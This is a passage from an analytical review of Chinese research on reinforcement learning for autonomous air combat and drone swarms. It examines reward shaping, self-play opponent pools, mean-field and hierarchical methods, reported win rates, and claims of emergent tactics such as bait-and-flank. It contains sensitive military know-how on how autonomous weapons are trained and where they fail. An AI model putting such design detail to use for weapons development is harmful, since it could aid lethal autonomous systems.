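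ACE-MAPPO's aircraft won most of their training engagements, so they evidently did not just circle. A rising reward curve alone would not have shown this.

Other Chinese groups have looked for rewards that are harder to exploit in this way. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven Integrating Design Methodology for Air Combat Strategy*, trained a team for a national air combat contest in which holding the center of the battlefield can break a tie. They wanted to reward holding the center without making it the main aim, so they set the value of one missile equal to the maximum total reward that all five aircraft could get by staying in the center for an entire match. They valued a drone at 2.5 missiles because they judged that shooting one down was worth two missiles but not three.

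They also rewarded the team for raising its chance of winning and penalized it for lowering that chance. A separate network, trained on recorded matches, predicts the probability p of winning from the current state. They convert p to φ = 2p − 1 and give a reward of γφ(next state) − φ(current state), multiplied by a constant. Ignoring the discount γ and the constant, a team gains 0.2 when a maneuver raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 and loses 0.2 if p falls back to 0.5. It therefore gets no net reward for repeatedly gaining and giving up the same good position, whereas the advantage term in ACE-MAPPO would reward it every time. This protection depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

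Another approach lets the training set the reward weights. *A preference-based reinforcement learning method of maneuver decision-making* describes software that compares engagements by their results and adjusts the weights of the step-by-step rewards until engagements with better results also earn higher rewards. In *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Shi and Zhou (2026) redistributed rewards because the result of an engagement arrives late. They reported a win rate above 75 percent and sample efficiency more than 55 percent higher than their baseline's. Liu and colleagues kept ACE-MAPPO's advantage term but added rewards for kills and penalties for losses, which provide part of the result earlier.

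### Self-play and the choice of opponents

If blue always fights a copy of its current policy, self-play can cycle through the same tactics without improving. Suppose there are only three ways to attack, where a high approach beats a level one, low beats high, and level beats low. A blue policy that favors the level approach learns to come in high against its copy. Once the copy does the same, blue learns to come in low, and then it returns to the level approach, even though it has beaten its latest opponent at every stage.

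Training against a fixed opponent prevents the circling but can lead to overfitting, in which a policy learns one opponent's habits instead of how to fight in general. Feng and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained separate policies, each against a single contest team. The policy trained against OP3 reached a reward of around 100, while the one trained against OP4, a team of about equal strength, reached around 50. Feng and colleagues attributed the difference to an obvious gap in OP3's play and remarked that reinforcement learning is good at finding such gaps. A policy that relies on the gap may do poorly against a team without it.

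Several groups have reported better results from self-play than from simpler training. Shan and Zhang used it for close-range combat in *Air combat intelligent decision-making method based on self-play and deep reinforcement learning* (2024), and their agent won more than 70 percent of its fights against an agent trained without it. The arms industry also uses the method. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom list addresses at CETC, the state electronics company, used it in *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree* (2026).

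Most designers who worry about circling and overfitting train against a pool of opponents, and must then decide how often to draw each one. *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* describes one way to automate this choice.

In ACE-MAPPO, the pool starts with a single rule-based opponent, which Li and colleagues call "an industry-leading expert agent developed by our laboratory". After each round of the evolutionary search, blue fights this opponent again. If blue wins more than half of these engagements, the software adds the current blue policy to the pool and makes the curriculum slightly harder. The pool holds up to 50 policies. When it exceeds that limit, the software removes policies much weaker or much stronger than the current blue policy.

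Each opponent j has a difficulty D_j, which is its win rate against the original rule-based opponent. The software draws opponents with probability

p(j) = (1/Z) × exp(−(D_j − μ)² / (2σ²))

μ is the difficulty at the center of the curriculum, σ controls how far the draw spreads around it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1, and the pool holds three opponents with difficulties of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, blue meets them in about 35, 57 and 8 percent of its episodes, respectively. Each time blue passes the test against the rule-based opponent, μ rises by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.8. Li and colleagues chose that ceiling to keep blue from meeting overwhelmingly strong opponents too early.

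The formula has a weakness because it reduces each opponent to one number. If an opponent that attacks from above and another that attacks from below both beat the rule-based aircraft 70 percent of the time, the formula gives them the same rating, even if blue can handle only one of them. Apart from the rule-based opponent, the pool contains only earlier versions of blue, so it is unlikely to include a style of fighting that blue never tried.

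Feng and colleagues choose blue's opponents at random, weighted by blue's own record against each one. If x is blue's win rate against an opponent, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to e^(−x). With win rates of 100, 50 and 20 percent against three opponents, blue meets them in about 21, 34 and 46 percent of its matches. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used (1 − x)^p instead, where p is a constant. With p at 2, the same three opponents would make up 0, 28 and 72 percent of blue's matches.

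Feng and colleagues preferred their version because blue still meets opponents it always beats, so it is less likely to forget how to beat them. Their method also gives more weight to any opponent whose style blue struggles against, regardless of how that opponent does against others.

### How well the trained pair fought

Over 2,500 training episodes, ACE-MAPPO's win rate rose quickly but unevenly, and settled at about 0.9 around the 1,000th episode. A pair of aircraft fighting its equals would win about as often as it lost, so the 0.9 also reflects the curriculum. Li and colleagues describe the curriculum as matching opponents to blue's ability, but most of those opponents must have been weaker than blue.

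The researchers compared ACE-MAPPO with four other algorithms: plain MAPPO, a variant called RMAPPO, an independent-learning version called IPPO, and an evolutionary method called EMARL. All five trained against opponents from the same curriculum, with the same core settings. ACE-MAPPO's average reward rose fastest and ended highest.

But the comparison is based on training episodes, which don't include the engagements fought during the evolutionary search. Every 20 episodes, six policies fight ten engagements each, which adds about 7,500 engagements over 2,500 episodes. The best copy's engagements are stored for the policy to learn from, and this additional experience may explain part of ACE-MAPPO's lead. Li and colleagues also do not say how many times they repeated the training from different random starting points. Sun and Tan, working in their own simulator, declined to rank two algorithms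 because they had run each only once.

Li and colleagues then ran a round robin of 1,000 engagements from random starting positions, pitting the trained ACE-MAPPO policy against policies from the other algorithms. They report a significant advantage over MAPPO, RMAPPO and EMARL and an overwhelming one over IPPO. The round robin is better evidence than the training curves because these opponents were not copies of the ACE-MAPPO policy. The test is still narrow, because all the policies were trained in the same simulator against the same opponents and could use the same ten commands, so none was likely to face tactics very different from those it had seen in training.

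Researchers tested the system by ablation, which means removing one part and training it again. Without the evolutionary search, the policy learned slowly at first. Without the store of past engagements, its win rate rose more slowly. Without the curriculum, the policy trained only against opponents of a fixed difficulty and reached a high win rate.

That last result could mean that the curriculum was unnecessary, but Li and colleagues attribute it to overfitting to a single strategy. This is plausible, because the policy trained without the curriculum could spend all of its training on one problem while the others faced increasingly hard opponents. The training curves alone cannot confirm it, because the policies earned their win rates against different opponents, so the rates are not directly comparable. Only a match between the policy without the curriculum and the complete one would settle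 the question, and the researchers report no such match.

### Twelve teams from an air combat contest

Feng and colleagues, also at the Institute of Automation, took their opponents from China's first national air intelligence contest, in which teams of programmers submitted policies for five-against-five battles. They worked with the simulation company Huaru and obtained the policies of 12 of the top 16 teams. Each side in the contest has one crewed aircraft with four missiles and four drones with two missiles each. A side loses if its crewed aircraft goes down or the side runs out of missiles. Every aircraft has complete information about the battle, which makes the contest easier in one respect than the two-against-two fights of Li and colleagues.

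The researchers first wrote a policy from expert knowledge, with adjustable settings for its style. They ran this scripted policy against the 12 teams and trained a neural network to imitate its choices from the records of those fights. They then trained the network further with MAPPO against all 12 teams, using 133 possible actions.

Even after that, the finished policy was partly scripted using human knowledge. Rules blocked pointless actions, such as firing at a target out of range, and the crewed aircraft followed an evasion procedure from the experts when a missile locked on to it.

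Feng and colleagues report a win rate of more than 70 percent in their abstract. In their results, the learned policy wins an average of 78 percent of the time and the scripted one 62 percent, but the results vary widely between opposing teams.

| Opponent | Scripted policy, wins (%) | Learned policy, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OP1 | 2 | 100 |
| OP2 | 72 | 53 |
| OP3 | 100 | 100 |
| OP4 | 60 | 41 |
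| OP5 | 100 | 100 |
| OP6 | 94 | 100 |
| OP7 | 56 | 100 |
| OP8 | 28 | 95 |
| OP9 | 100 | 67 |
| OP10 | 100 | 100 |
| OP11 | 4 | 60 |
| OP12 | 36 | 21 |

The learned policy won less than 70 percent of its matches against five of the teams, and lost most of its matches against OP12. It did better than the script against five teams, the same against three and worse against four. Its higher average comes mainly from a few very large gains, especially against OP1. All 12 teams were also training opponents, so the results show how well one policy can learn to handle a dozen known opponents, but give little indication of how it would do against a new one.

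Feng and colleagues saw the circling problem in practice when they matched the teams against one another. Some styles tended to beat others, and the group concluded that probably no policy does well against every opponent. The obvious response is to add opponents to the training, which takes many more matches. With six opponents, the learned policy passed a 70 percent win rate after about 5,000 matches. With 11 or 12, it needed about 50,000 to pass 60 percent.

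## How is training extended from a few aircraft to a swarm?

With ten commands each, two aircraft have 100 joint actions and forty have 10⁴⁰. A computer that checked a billion joint actions per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years for a single time step. In flight, each aircraft chooses only among its own ten commands, so this search is unnecessary. The difficulty is in training, because the value of a left turn depends on what the other 39 aircraft did, and even a very long training run covers almost none of the possible combinations.

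A central critic built to take in data from 40 aircraft also has no natural way to handle 39 after one is lost. *Represented Value Function Approach for Large Scale Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) left two well-known algorithms out of its comparison because they could not handle changes in the number of agents during the battle.

Designers can save effort by giving similar aircraft the same network, as ACE-MAPPO does, or by adding aircraft gradually during training. *Collective cooperative intelligence* mentions both methods but concludes that MARL researchers still know little about cooperation in large groups. Chinese work on swarms also uses mean-field learning, which replaces a drone's many neighbors with one average neighbor, and hierarchy, which divides each decision between an upper and a lower layer.

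### One average neighbor

A value function, Q, estimates the future reward from taking an action in a given situation. A complete version for drone j in a swarm of N drones would be Qʲ(s, a¹, a², …, aᴺ), where s is the state and a¹ through aᴺ are the actions of all the drones. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced this with Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ), where aʲ is the drone's own action and āʲ is the average action of its neighbors.

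The simplification takes two steps. The first treats the value as an average over pairs, each made up of drone j and one of its Nʲ neighbors:

Qʲ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ) = (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ)

The second, described in the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), expresses each neighbor's action as the average action plus a deviation, aᵏ = āʲ + δaʲᵏ. The deviations sum to zero, so they cancel if the value changes roughly in proportion to a neighbor's action. That leaves only two participants, the drone and an imaginary average neighbor.

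Designers average commands such as "turn left" and "climb" by writing each one as a list of ten digits, with a 1 for the chosen command and a 0 for the others. If three of four neighbors turn left and one climbs, the average has 0.75 under "turn left" and 0.25 under "climb". The average has ten entries whether the drone has four neighbors or 39, so losing a neighbor doesn't change its length.

The first step leaves out effects that need two neighbors at once, such as a decoy that is useful only if another drone is ready to shoot. The second removes the record of which neighbor did what.

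Suppose drone j has two neighbors on its left and two on its right. In one case, the left pair turns left and the right pair turns right, so the group spreads out. In the other, the left pair turns right and the right pair turns left, toward drone j's path. The average action in both cases is half left and half right. If the drones' positions are also the same, Q receives identical inputs and assigns the same value to flying straight ahead, even though doing so risks a collision in the second case.

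Four neighbors with ten commands each have 10,000 possible combinations of actions, but the average of their actions can take only 715 different values. With 39 neighbors, there are 10³⁹ combinations and about 1.7 billion possible averages.

The calculation is also circular, because each drone's choice depends on its neighbors' choices, which depend on its own. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version that avoids this by using the neighbors' average action, ā, from the previous time step. The drone then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a, ā)). An action whose Q-value is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 3.

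If this kind of policy receives neighbors' actions only as ten numbers, testers can vary those numbers systematically and record how the drone's choices change. However, having only those numbers makes accidents harder to investigate. If drone j suddenly leaves the formation, its recorded inputs may show that half of its neighbors turned right, but not which ones, so investigators would need separate records from every drone.

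Much of the early evidence for the method comes from Battle, a grid game in which two armies fight. The standard version has 64 identical agents on each side. Each agent has 21 actions: it can do nothing, move to one of 12 nearby squares or attack one of the eight squares around it. One army therefore has about 4 × 10⁸⁴ joint actions, far more than forty aircraft with ten commands each would have. In the original 2018 paper, agents trained with mean-field Q-learning clearly outperformed agents that learned independently. The agents in the 2020 comparison trained through 2,000 rounds of self-play.

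In the grid game Battle, an agent that chooses an empty square simply arrives there, with no momentum or turning circle, and its attacks reach the enemy instantly. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), whose subtitle refers to scaling MARL to thousands of agents, still includes Battle among its tests. Handling many agents in such a game is weak evidence that a method would work for aircraft.

### Giving some neighbors more weight

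According to *Adaptive mean field multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a paper from Xi'an Jiaotong University, the plain average assumes all neighbors have an equal and vanishingly small influence. This is unrealistic for drones, because a neighbor about to collide with drone j matters more than one at the edge of the formation.

*Weighted mean field reinforcement learning for large-scale UAV swarm confrontation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, combines a drone's neighbors into a weighted average called a virtual UAV. The neighbors send the drone their actions and observations. An attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns which inputs to favor, sets each neighbor's weight.

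In the earlier example, suppose the two neighbors on the left are close and get a weight of 0.4 each, while the two on the right are farther and get 0.1 each. When the group spreads out, the weighted average is 0.8 left and 0.2 right. When the drones converge, it is 0.2 left and 0.8 right, so the network can distinguish the two formations. If all four neighbors were equally close and got equal weights, the two averages would again be identical.

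The group reports in its abstract that experiments in its own simulated environment confirmed that the method is effective and scalable. The abstract gives no swarm sizes or win rates, so the claim about scale is hard to assess. The method also depends on neighboring aircraft exchanging data over links that an enemy could jam.

*DAFRL* (2026) extends the idea to swarms with different types of drone. Northwestern Polytechnical University's catalog lists the paper, but its affiliations are the PLA's Air Force Engineering University and an Institute of Optoelectronics and Intelligence. A network that monitors the environment sets a weight for each type of drone. In a swarm of 30 scouts and 10 armed drones, for example, the scouts account for three-quarters of a plain average. If each armed drone counts three times as much as a scout, the two types have equal influence.

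The abstract claims better efficiency, accuracy and stability in simulated fights between red and blue swarms, but again gives no sizes or win rates. According to the abstract, the system also updates its reward function and its model of the environment in real time. If those updates continue after launch and affect what the drones do, tests on an earlier version may not apply to the swarm in the air.

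The clearest numbers come from a Beihang University study, *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained defenders to intercept attackers before they reached a hemisphere around a protected site. Its system, EMFAC, converts the actions of different kinds of aircraft into a common form, then averages them. It also uses attention to pick out the most relevant neighbors. The researchers removed each of these parts separately in tests with 20 defenders against 20 attackers.

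| Version | Successful interceptions (%) |
|---|---|
| Older method, with a separate average for each type | 42.1 |
| New average, no attention | 42.9 |
| Older average, with attention | 57.8 |
| New average, with attention | 65.8 |

The new average made almost no difference until the researchers combined it with attention. Attention alone added nearly 16 percentage points, although results varied considerably between training runs. This suggests that the defenders' main difficulty was working out which neighbors mattered, which a better average does not solve.

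The attention weights are easy to display. In a five-against-five example, most of the weight went to drones that were nearby or flying in a similar direction, which makes sense for avoiding collisions. But EMFAC uses the average and the weights only in the critic, during training. The policy that controls the drone uses the original observations, so the weights show what influenced the critic's estimates, not necessarily why a drone turned.

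### A layer that assigns targets

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a hierarchy of policies to an army, in which higher command gives general orders and lower levels carry them out. Each layer has fewer choices, and designers can reuse a lower-level skill for many aircraft of the same kind.

Some systems discover their own subtasks. *Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (2025) chooses them in advance, because discovering them takes more training and can produce incomplete subtasks. Subtasks chosen by people also have readable names.

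Wu, Liu and colleagues built a hierarchy for a pursuit game in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty* (2024). Three of the four work at Beihang and the other at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Equal numbers of pursuers and evaders move on a flat 40-by-20-meter field with four moving obstacles, and the evaders try to reach a target behind the pursuers. The evaders' top speeds are 0.6 to 1 meter per second, compared with 0.5 for the pursuers, so chasing from behind rarely works. A pursuer catches an evader by getting within 0.6 to 1 meter of it, and neither can move after that.

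With 20 on each side, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to give every pursuer a target. The upper layer assigns the pursuers one at a time, so it compares 20 options on 20 occasions. Its reward starts from an estimate of each pursuer's chance of catching an evader,

q = ρ / (ρ + d)

where ρ is the pursuer's capture radius and d is its distance from the evader. A pursuer with a radius of 1 meter at a distance of 4 meters has a q of 0.2. Two such pursuers chasing the same evader have a combined chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The reward multiplies this chance by the evader's top speed, because faster evaders are more dangerous.

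If one pursuer is already chasing an evader with a top speed of 1 meter per second, sending a second pursuer after it adds 0.16 to the reward. Sending the second pursuer after an unassigned evader at the same distance with a top speed of 0.6 meters per second adds only 0.12, so this part of the reward favors sending both after the faster evader. In later training, the upper layer is also rewarded for captures and for how well the lower layer carries out its assignments.

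The lower layer plans the paths. Each pursuer observes its own state, its assigned evader, its nearest neighbor and the nearest obstacle, then chooses a speed and direction. It earns more reward for getting closer to its evader and loses reward for coming too near obstacles or other pursuers. The researchers trained this layer with the multi-agent version of DDPG, using a central critic.

The two layers also need a schedule. If the upper layer reassigns targets too rarely, pursuers keep chasing evaders they can no longer catch. To set the interval, several neural networks predict the situation after the next group of steps. The software combines their predictions and uses the variance, V, as a measure of uncertainty. The number of steps until the next assignment is

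H = ⌊H_base − ωV⌋

where ω is a constant, the brackets mean rounding down, and H must stay within fixed limits. If H_base is 20 and ω is 10, a V of 0.3 gives an interval of 17 steps and a V of 0.9 gives 11. In the experiments, the layers interacted more often in the middle of an engagement, when the pursuers met evaders and obstacles. Fixed intervals of 13, 16 and 19 steps all led to lower rewards by the end of training.

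This estimate may be least reliable when a commander needs it most, against an enemy that behaves differently from the evaders in training. Those evaders all followed the same rule, so the networks could all make the same wrong prediction about such an enemy.

The researchers tested the trained pursuers in 100 new simulated games at each size. For the largest size in the table, they used the policy trained with 20 on each side.

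| Pursuers and evaders | Hierarchy, wins (%) | Learning without layers (%) | Bio-inspired written method (%) | Expert rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 94 | 77 | 85 | 86 |
| 15 against 15 | 90 | 70 | 83 | 79 |
| 20 against 20 | 87 | 69 | 80 | 72 |
| 35 against 35 | 83 | 65 | 75 | 62 |

The paper reports about 90 percent wins with "twenty to forty agents", but that range counts both sides, so the learned swarm had at most 20 members in those tests. A seven-point lead over the bio-inspired method could be chance in a single set of 100 games, but the hierarchy was ahead at every size. It also made decisions much faster, taking 1.87 seconds in total with 20 pursuers, compared with 25.3 seconds for the bio-inspired method.

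The definition of a win matters more for defense than these differences. The pursuers win if they catch more than half of the evaders. Against 20 evaders, they can catch 11, let nine reach the target and still win. If the evaders were armed drones attacking a ship, letting nine through would probably be a disaster.

The evaders were also easy to predict. They followed a formula that pulled them toward the target and pushed them away from pursuers, other evaders and obstacles. They did not adapt when they lost, so the pursuers may have overfitted to this one formula.

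The robot experiment was much smaller, with three pursuers facing three evaders among stationary obstacles. The pursuers caught all three evaders without a collision. The researchers used the networks from simulation without retraining them. An indoor motion-capture system supplied every robot's position, software calculated what each robot would have observed, and a ground control system sent the commands. The test showed that the networks could steer real machines, but the robots did not have to find one another with their own sensors.

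### What the two layers reveal

Wu and colleagues suggest that their approach points toward "a solution to interpretable intelligence". The target assignments do give people something useful to inspect. A screen can show that pursuer 2 is chasing evader 7, and software can block an assignment to a forbidden target before the lower layer acts on it. A swarm in which every drone chooses its movements directly from observations has no explicit list of assignments to inspect.

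But the list doesn't show why the network selected evader 7 or determine the path that pursuer 2 will take. The assignments can also change every 13 to 19 steps. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the group's next system, a person would have less than two seconds to review all 20. The upper layer is also centralized, so pursuers that lost their link to it would stop receiving new targets.

The next system, described in *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), moved more of the decisions to individual agents. Each agent had its own upper layer and four tasks: searching, escaping, supporting and chasing. Both sides could now shoot, with a 50 percent chance of hitting a target up to 1 meter away. The agents still relied on a global planner that stored the paths of all enemies and sent out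 destinations for searching and escaping.

With five, seven or nine agents on each side, the system won 81 to 85 percent of its fights against two scripted opponents. Its upper layer uses the lower layer's rewards to learn how well its assignments work in practice. When the researchers stopped sending it those rewards, the system's win rate in five-against-five fights against expert rules fell from 82 to 53 percent, which made it hardly better than the script.

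The task names can mislead an inspector. An agent may chase an enemy that the system classifies as being at a disadvantage, but the system calculates this only from the angle between the agent's direction of travel and the line to the enemy. When two agents fly straight at each other, the formula gives each the maximum advantage over the other. A screen could therefore show "chasing, enemy at a disadvantage" when the agent is about to be shot. Because people wrote the formula, an officer can discover this by reading the definition as well as the label.

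### Larger swarms, simpler fights

The largest tests leave out much of what makes air combat difficult.

| System | Largest simulated fight | Movement | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-MAPPO | 2 against 2 | Three-dimensional flight, with missiles | Rule-based aircraft and earlier policies |
| 2025 task system | 20 against 20 | Flat field, instant turns | Two scripted methods |
| 2024 pursuit system | 35 against 35 | Flat field, instant turns | One scripted method |
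| EMFAC | 50 against 50 | Three-dimensional flight, with wind | Attackers that head for the best point of entry |
| Battle | 64 against 64 | Squares on a grid | Another learning program |

In both of Wu's systems, an agent's next position is its current position plus its chosen velocity multiplied by the length of the time step. An agent can therefore reverse direction at full speed without slowing down first, which no fixed-wing drone can do.

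EMFAC shows that a large swarm does not have to be confined to a flat field. Its aircraft have 16 combinations of control method, speed and response to wind, and some can change direction only gradually. However, its defenders intercept by getting close instead of firing missiles, and they receive the positions of the attackers and other defenders without searching for them by radar. A standard, human-written matching procedure assigns each defender its attacker. Even with these simplifications, interceptions became less frequent and collisions more frequent as the number of aircraft grew.

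EMFAC's physical test was as small as the ACE-MAPPO simulation. Two small quadcopters defended against two others in a 2-by-2-meter area, while a central motion-capture system tracked all four. EMFAC succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for a method in which each drone learned independently. With only two defenders, the experiment could not show whether EMFAC's methods for coordinating dozens of aircraft work outside a simulator.

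## Which tactics appear that nobody programmed?

An emergent tactic is a coordinated pattern that arises in training although the designers neither programmed it nor directly rewarded it. Designers usually write the individual commands that a learned policy chooses from, such as the weave and the notch in ACE-MAPPO, but they don't have to specify how several aircraft combine those commands.

A recording of a fight cannot show that a tactic is emergent. Two drones that close in on an enemy from both sides look the same whether an engineer scripted the pincer, the designers rewarded it, or the drones learned it by trial and error. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to check the list of commands, the reward and any other training signal. The pincer also has to recur, because two drones flying almost at random will sometimes form one by accident. If the drones are coordinating, each should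 behave differently when its partner is missing.

### Early claims of new tactics

Haiyin Piao and colleagues made one of the first Chinese claims that agents had developed tactics nobody programmed in *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They argued that pilots had been able to discover good beyond-visual-range tactics only in actual combat, which is rare. Their agents instead learned from scratch by self-play in a simulator. The researchers used reward shaping, adding rewards for key events during a fight, to speed up early training. They reported that "multiple valuable air combat tactical behaviors emerged progressively", but in the abstract they didn't name the behaviors or explain how they identified them.

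In 2021, Sun and colleagues, including Piao, made the stronger claim that their algorithm, Multi-Agent Hierarchical Policy Gradient (MAHPG), had surpassed experts. They also credited it with "Air Combat Tactics Interplay Adaptation", which seems to mean adjusting its tactics to the opponent's. The abstract again names no maneuver. It cites as evidence that MAHPG outperformed other air combat methods in attack and defense.

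A program can beat other programs with tactics that any fighter pilot would recognize. To show that a tactic goes beyond expert knowledge, researchers would have to find that experienced pilots don't recognize it in recordings, or that they lose when they fly against it, and the abstract describes neither test.

A new tactic can also result from a flaw in the simulator. Gorton and colleagues list the work of Piao's and Sun's teams as a single study of tactics and uncrewed combat aircraft in a custom-built simulator, and caution that such simulators need sufficient validation. If simulated missiles lose their target too easily when it dives, for example, self-play will probably produce frequent diving, a new tactic that reflects the simulator's error.

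Despite these doubts, the arms industry has reason to follow the work. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence*, by Sun, Piao and three others, lists the aircraft maker AVIC among its affiliations. Gorton and colleagues also think learning agents could help develop tactics, since the agents can explore new strategies with few restrictions.

Some of the same researchers later made a more modest claim and tried to measure the variety of tactics. In *Discovering Expert-Level Air Combat Knowledge via Deep Excitatory-Inhibitory Factorized Reinforcement Learning*, Piao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed library of expert-written maneuvers gives a policy too few tactics and leaves it vulnerable to an opponent with new ones. Their algorithm breaks maneuvers into parts that training can recombine, and learns when to make the next decision. They reported a 62 percent win rate and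 a 2.85-fold increase in coverage of the "global tactic space".

Coverage is a better measure than a few striking recordings, but it counts poor tactics as well as useful ones. If researchers divide the possible ways of fighting into 1,000 types and an older method uses 100 of them, a policy that uses 285 has 2.85 times the coverage, even if most of the additional types are poor. Piao and colleagues described many of the discovered tactics as "comparable to" human experts' knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying they surpass it, though a commander may find it more reassuring.

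Other systems leave less room for discovery. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft close-range air combat*, designed three subtasks and used self-play to train a policy for each. An upper layer then learned to select a target and a subtask for each aircraft. The researchers found "effective cooperative behavior" in formations of equal and unequal size. Cooperation in such a system can be emergent even though people designed the subtasks.

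### Roles in DRG-MAPPO

Liu and colleagues at the Institute of Automation describe the tactics much more fully in their September 2026 paper on DRG-MAPPO (DRG stands for Dynamic Role-Graph). The two-against-two battle is nearly the same as in ACE-MAPPO, but it ends after 800 seconds. The policy has 12 commands, including turns of 30 or 60 degrees toward the target.

Each aircraft's software represents the battle as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points are the aircraft, its partner, the enemies it has detected and the incoming missiles. A graph attention network gives each pair of points a score for how much one matters to the other, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If an enemy, a missile and the partner have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network combines its information about them in those proportions. Chinese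 air combat researchers had used graph attention before. Gorton and colleagues describe work by Han's team, which they group with Piao's and Sun's, that used it to find each aircraft's most important ally and enemy.

An upper policy then gives each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, and a lower policy chooses commands based on that role. The upper policy draws a new role only every T_role steps. If T_role were 10, an aircraft that became a supporter at step 20 could not change roles until step 30. Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent rapid switching, which made training unstable, and to let each aircraft predict its partner's behavior. They don't report the value of T_role.

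The formula does not guarantee that the two aircraft will take different roles, because each draws its own. For example, with two roles, Blue 1 might become the leader with a probability of 0.9 and Blue 2 with a probability of 0.1. If the draws are independent, both become leaders 9 percent of the time and both become supporters another 9 percent. In those cases, the pair would have no division of labor until the next draw. Always taking the most probable role would avoid this, but Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the finished policy does so.

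DRG-MAPPO's win rate peaked at 87 percent during training, so its typical win rate late in training was probably somewhat lower. For the first 800 of 2,500 episodes, it learned about as slowly as the methods it was compared with. Early rewards averaged around −450, largely because aircraft flew out of the area or were shot down by missiles. It moved clearly ahead after about 1,250 episodes. Liu and colleagues call the result state of the art, but they don't name ACE-MAPPO, their own institute's earlier system, among the methods in the comparison.

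The researchers also matched all the trained policies against one another for 200 episodes per pair. DRG-MAPPO won 69.9 percent on average. Chance can easily move a 200-episode result between equal policies by 7 points in either direction, so a lead this large is unlikely to be luck.

The cross-play result shows that the policy can beat opponents it didn't train against, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that it did not overfit to "a single training opponent". But the other opponents may have been stronger, so the result doesn't show how much of the 87 percent depended on the training opponent.

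### The bait and the flank attack

The evidence for the tactics is a single recorded engagement in which two blue aircraft fight a red pair that follows a rule-based policy. One blue aircraft, the supporter, flies on toward the enemy and draws its fire, while the leader moves out to the side to attack from an angle. Liu and colleagues call this "bait-and-flank". After evading the red missiles, both blue aircraft launch at the same enemy from different directions (focus-fire). As the danger decreases, the supporter switches from defense to attack and hits the target.

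This tactic makes sense because an enemy that turns to face the supporter exposes its side to the leader, and an enemy evading one missile may turn into the path of another.

Liu and colleagues write that the supporter "deliberately" holds its course to draw fire, but the reward suggests a simpler explanation. The reward's advantage term, carried over from ACE-MAPPO, favors flying straight at the enemy, even for an aircraft that has learned nothing about decoys. A scripted opponent that fires at whatever approaches it would then fire at that aircraft.

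The leader's turn is harder to explain this way because it lowers the advantage term. The leader may have learned to attack from the side because that worked, while the supporter just did what earned it reward at every step. The tactic would still be effective, but only the leader would have learned anything about it.

Researchers could test this by removing the leader from the simulation. If the supporter flies the same course alone, it is not adjusting its behavior to create an opening for a partner. They could also change the red script so that it fires at the aircraft on the flank, and see whether the blue pair switches roles or loses. Counting how often bait-and-flank appears over several hundred fights would show whether it is the pair's usual method or happened only in the recorded fight. Liu and colleagues report none of these tests, so the recording shows only that the policy can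 produce the pattern, not how often it does so or why.

### How the designers encouraged focus-fire

Liu and colleagues say that cooperative behaviors such as focus-fire are "not explicitly rewarded". In the narrow sense this is correct, since the reward contains no bonus for attacking the same enemy. But training also includes a second task, in which the network has to predict which enemy is the best target. The researchers supply the right answers by giving each enemy a score and labeling the one with the lowest score as the primary target:

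score = d − α₁L_own + α₂L_enemy − α₃M

Here d is the distance to the enemy. L_own and L_enemy are 1 or 0 depending on radar locks. L_own is presumably 1 when the aircraft has locked on to the enemy, and L_enemy when the enemy has locked on to the aircraft. M is the number of friendly missiles already tracking the enemy. The three α values are constants that the paper does not give.

The score falls as M rises, so under the labels an enemy becomes a better target once a partner has fired at it. In an example where α₂ is 10 and α₃ is 15, Red 1 is 40 kilometers away, Red 2 is 50 kilometers away, and the blue aircraft has not locked on to either.

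| Situation | Score of Red 1 | Score of Red 2 | Labeled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missiles in flight | 40 | 50 | Red 1 |
| The partner's missile is tracking Red 2 | 40 | 50 − 15 = 35 | Red 2 |
| Red 2 has also locked on to the aircraft | 40 | 50 − 15 + 10 = 45 | Red 1 |
| The partner fires a second missile at Red 2 | 40 | 50 − 30 + 10 = 30 | Red 2 |

The partner's first launch moves the label from the nearer enemy to the farther one. A person wrote this preference into training, and it is nearly an instruction to focus fire.

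The labels may also encourage part of the flank attack. Suppose both red aircraft are 45 kilometers from the leader, with Red 1 locked on to the supporter and Red 2 locked on to the leader. For the leader, Red 1 scores 45 and Red 2 scores 55, so the labeled target is Red 1, which has the lower score because it is locked on to the supporter. The score includes nothing that would lead the supporter to attract Red 1 in the first place.

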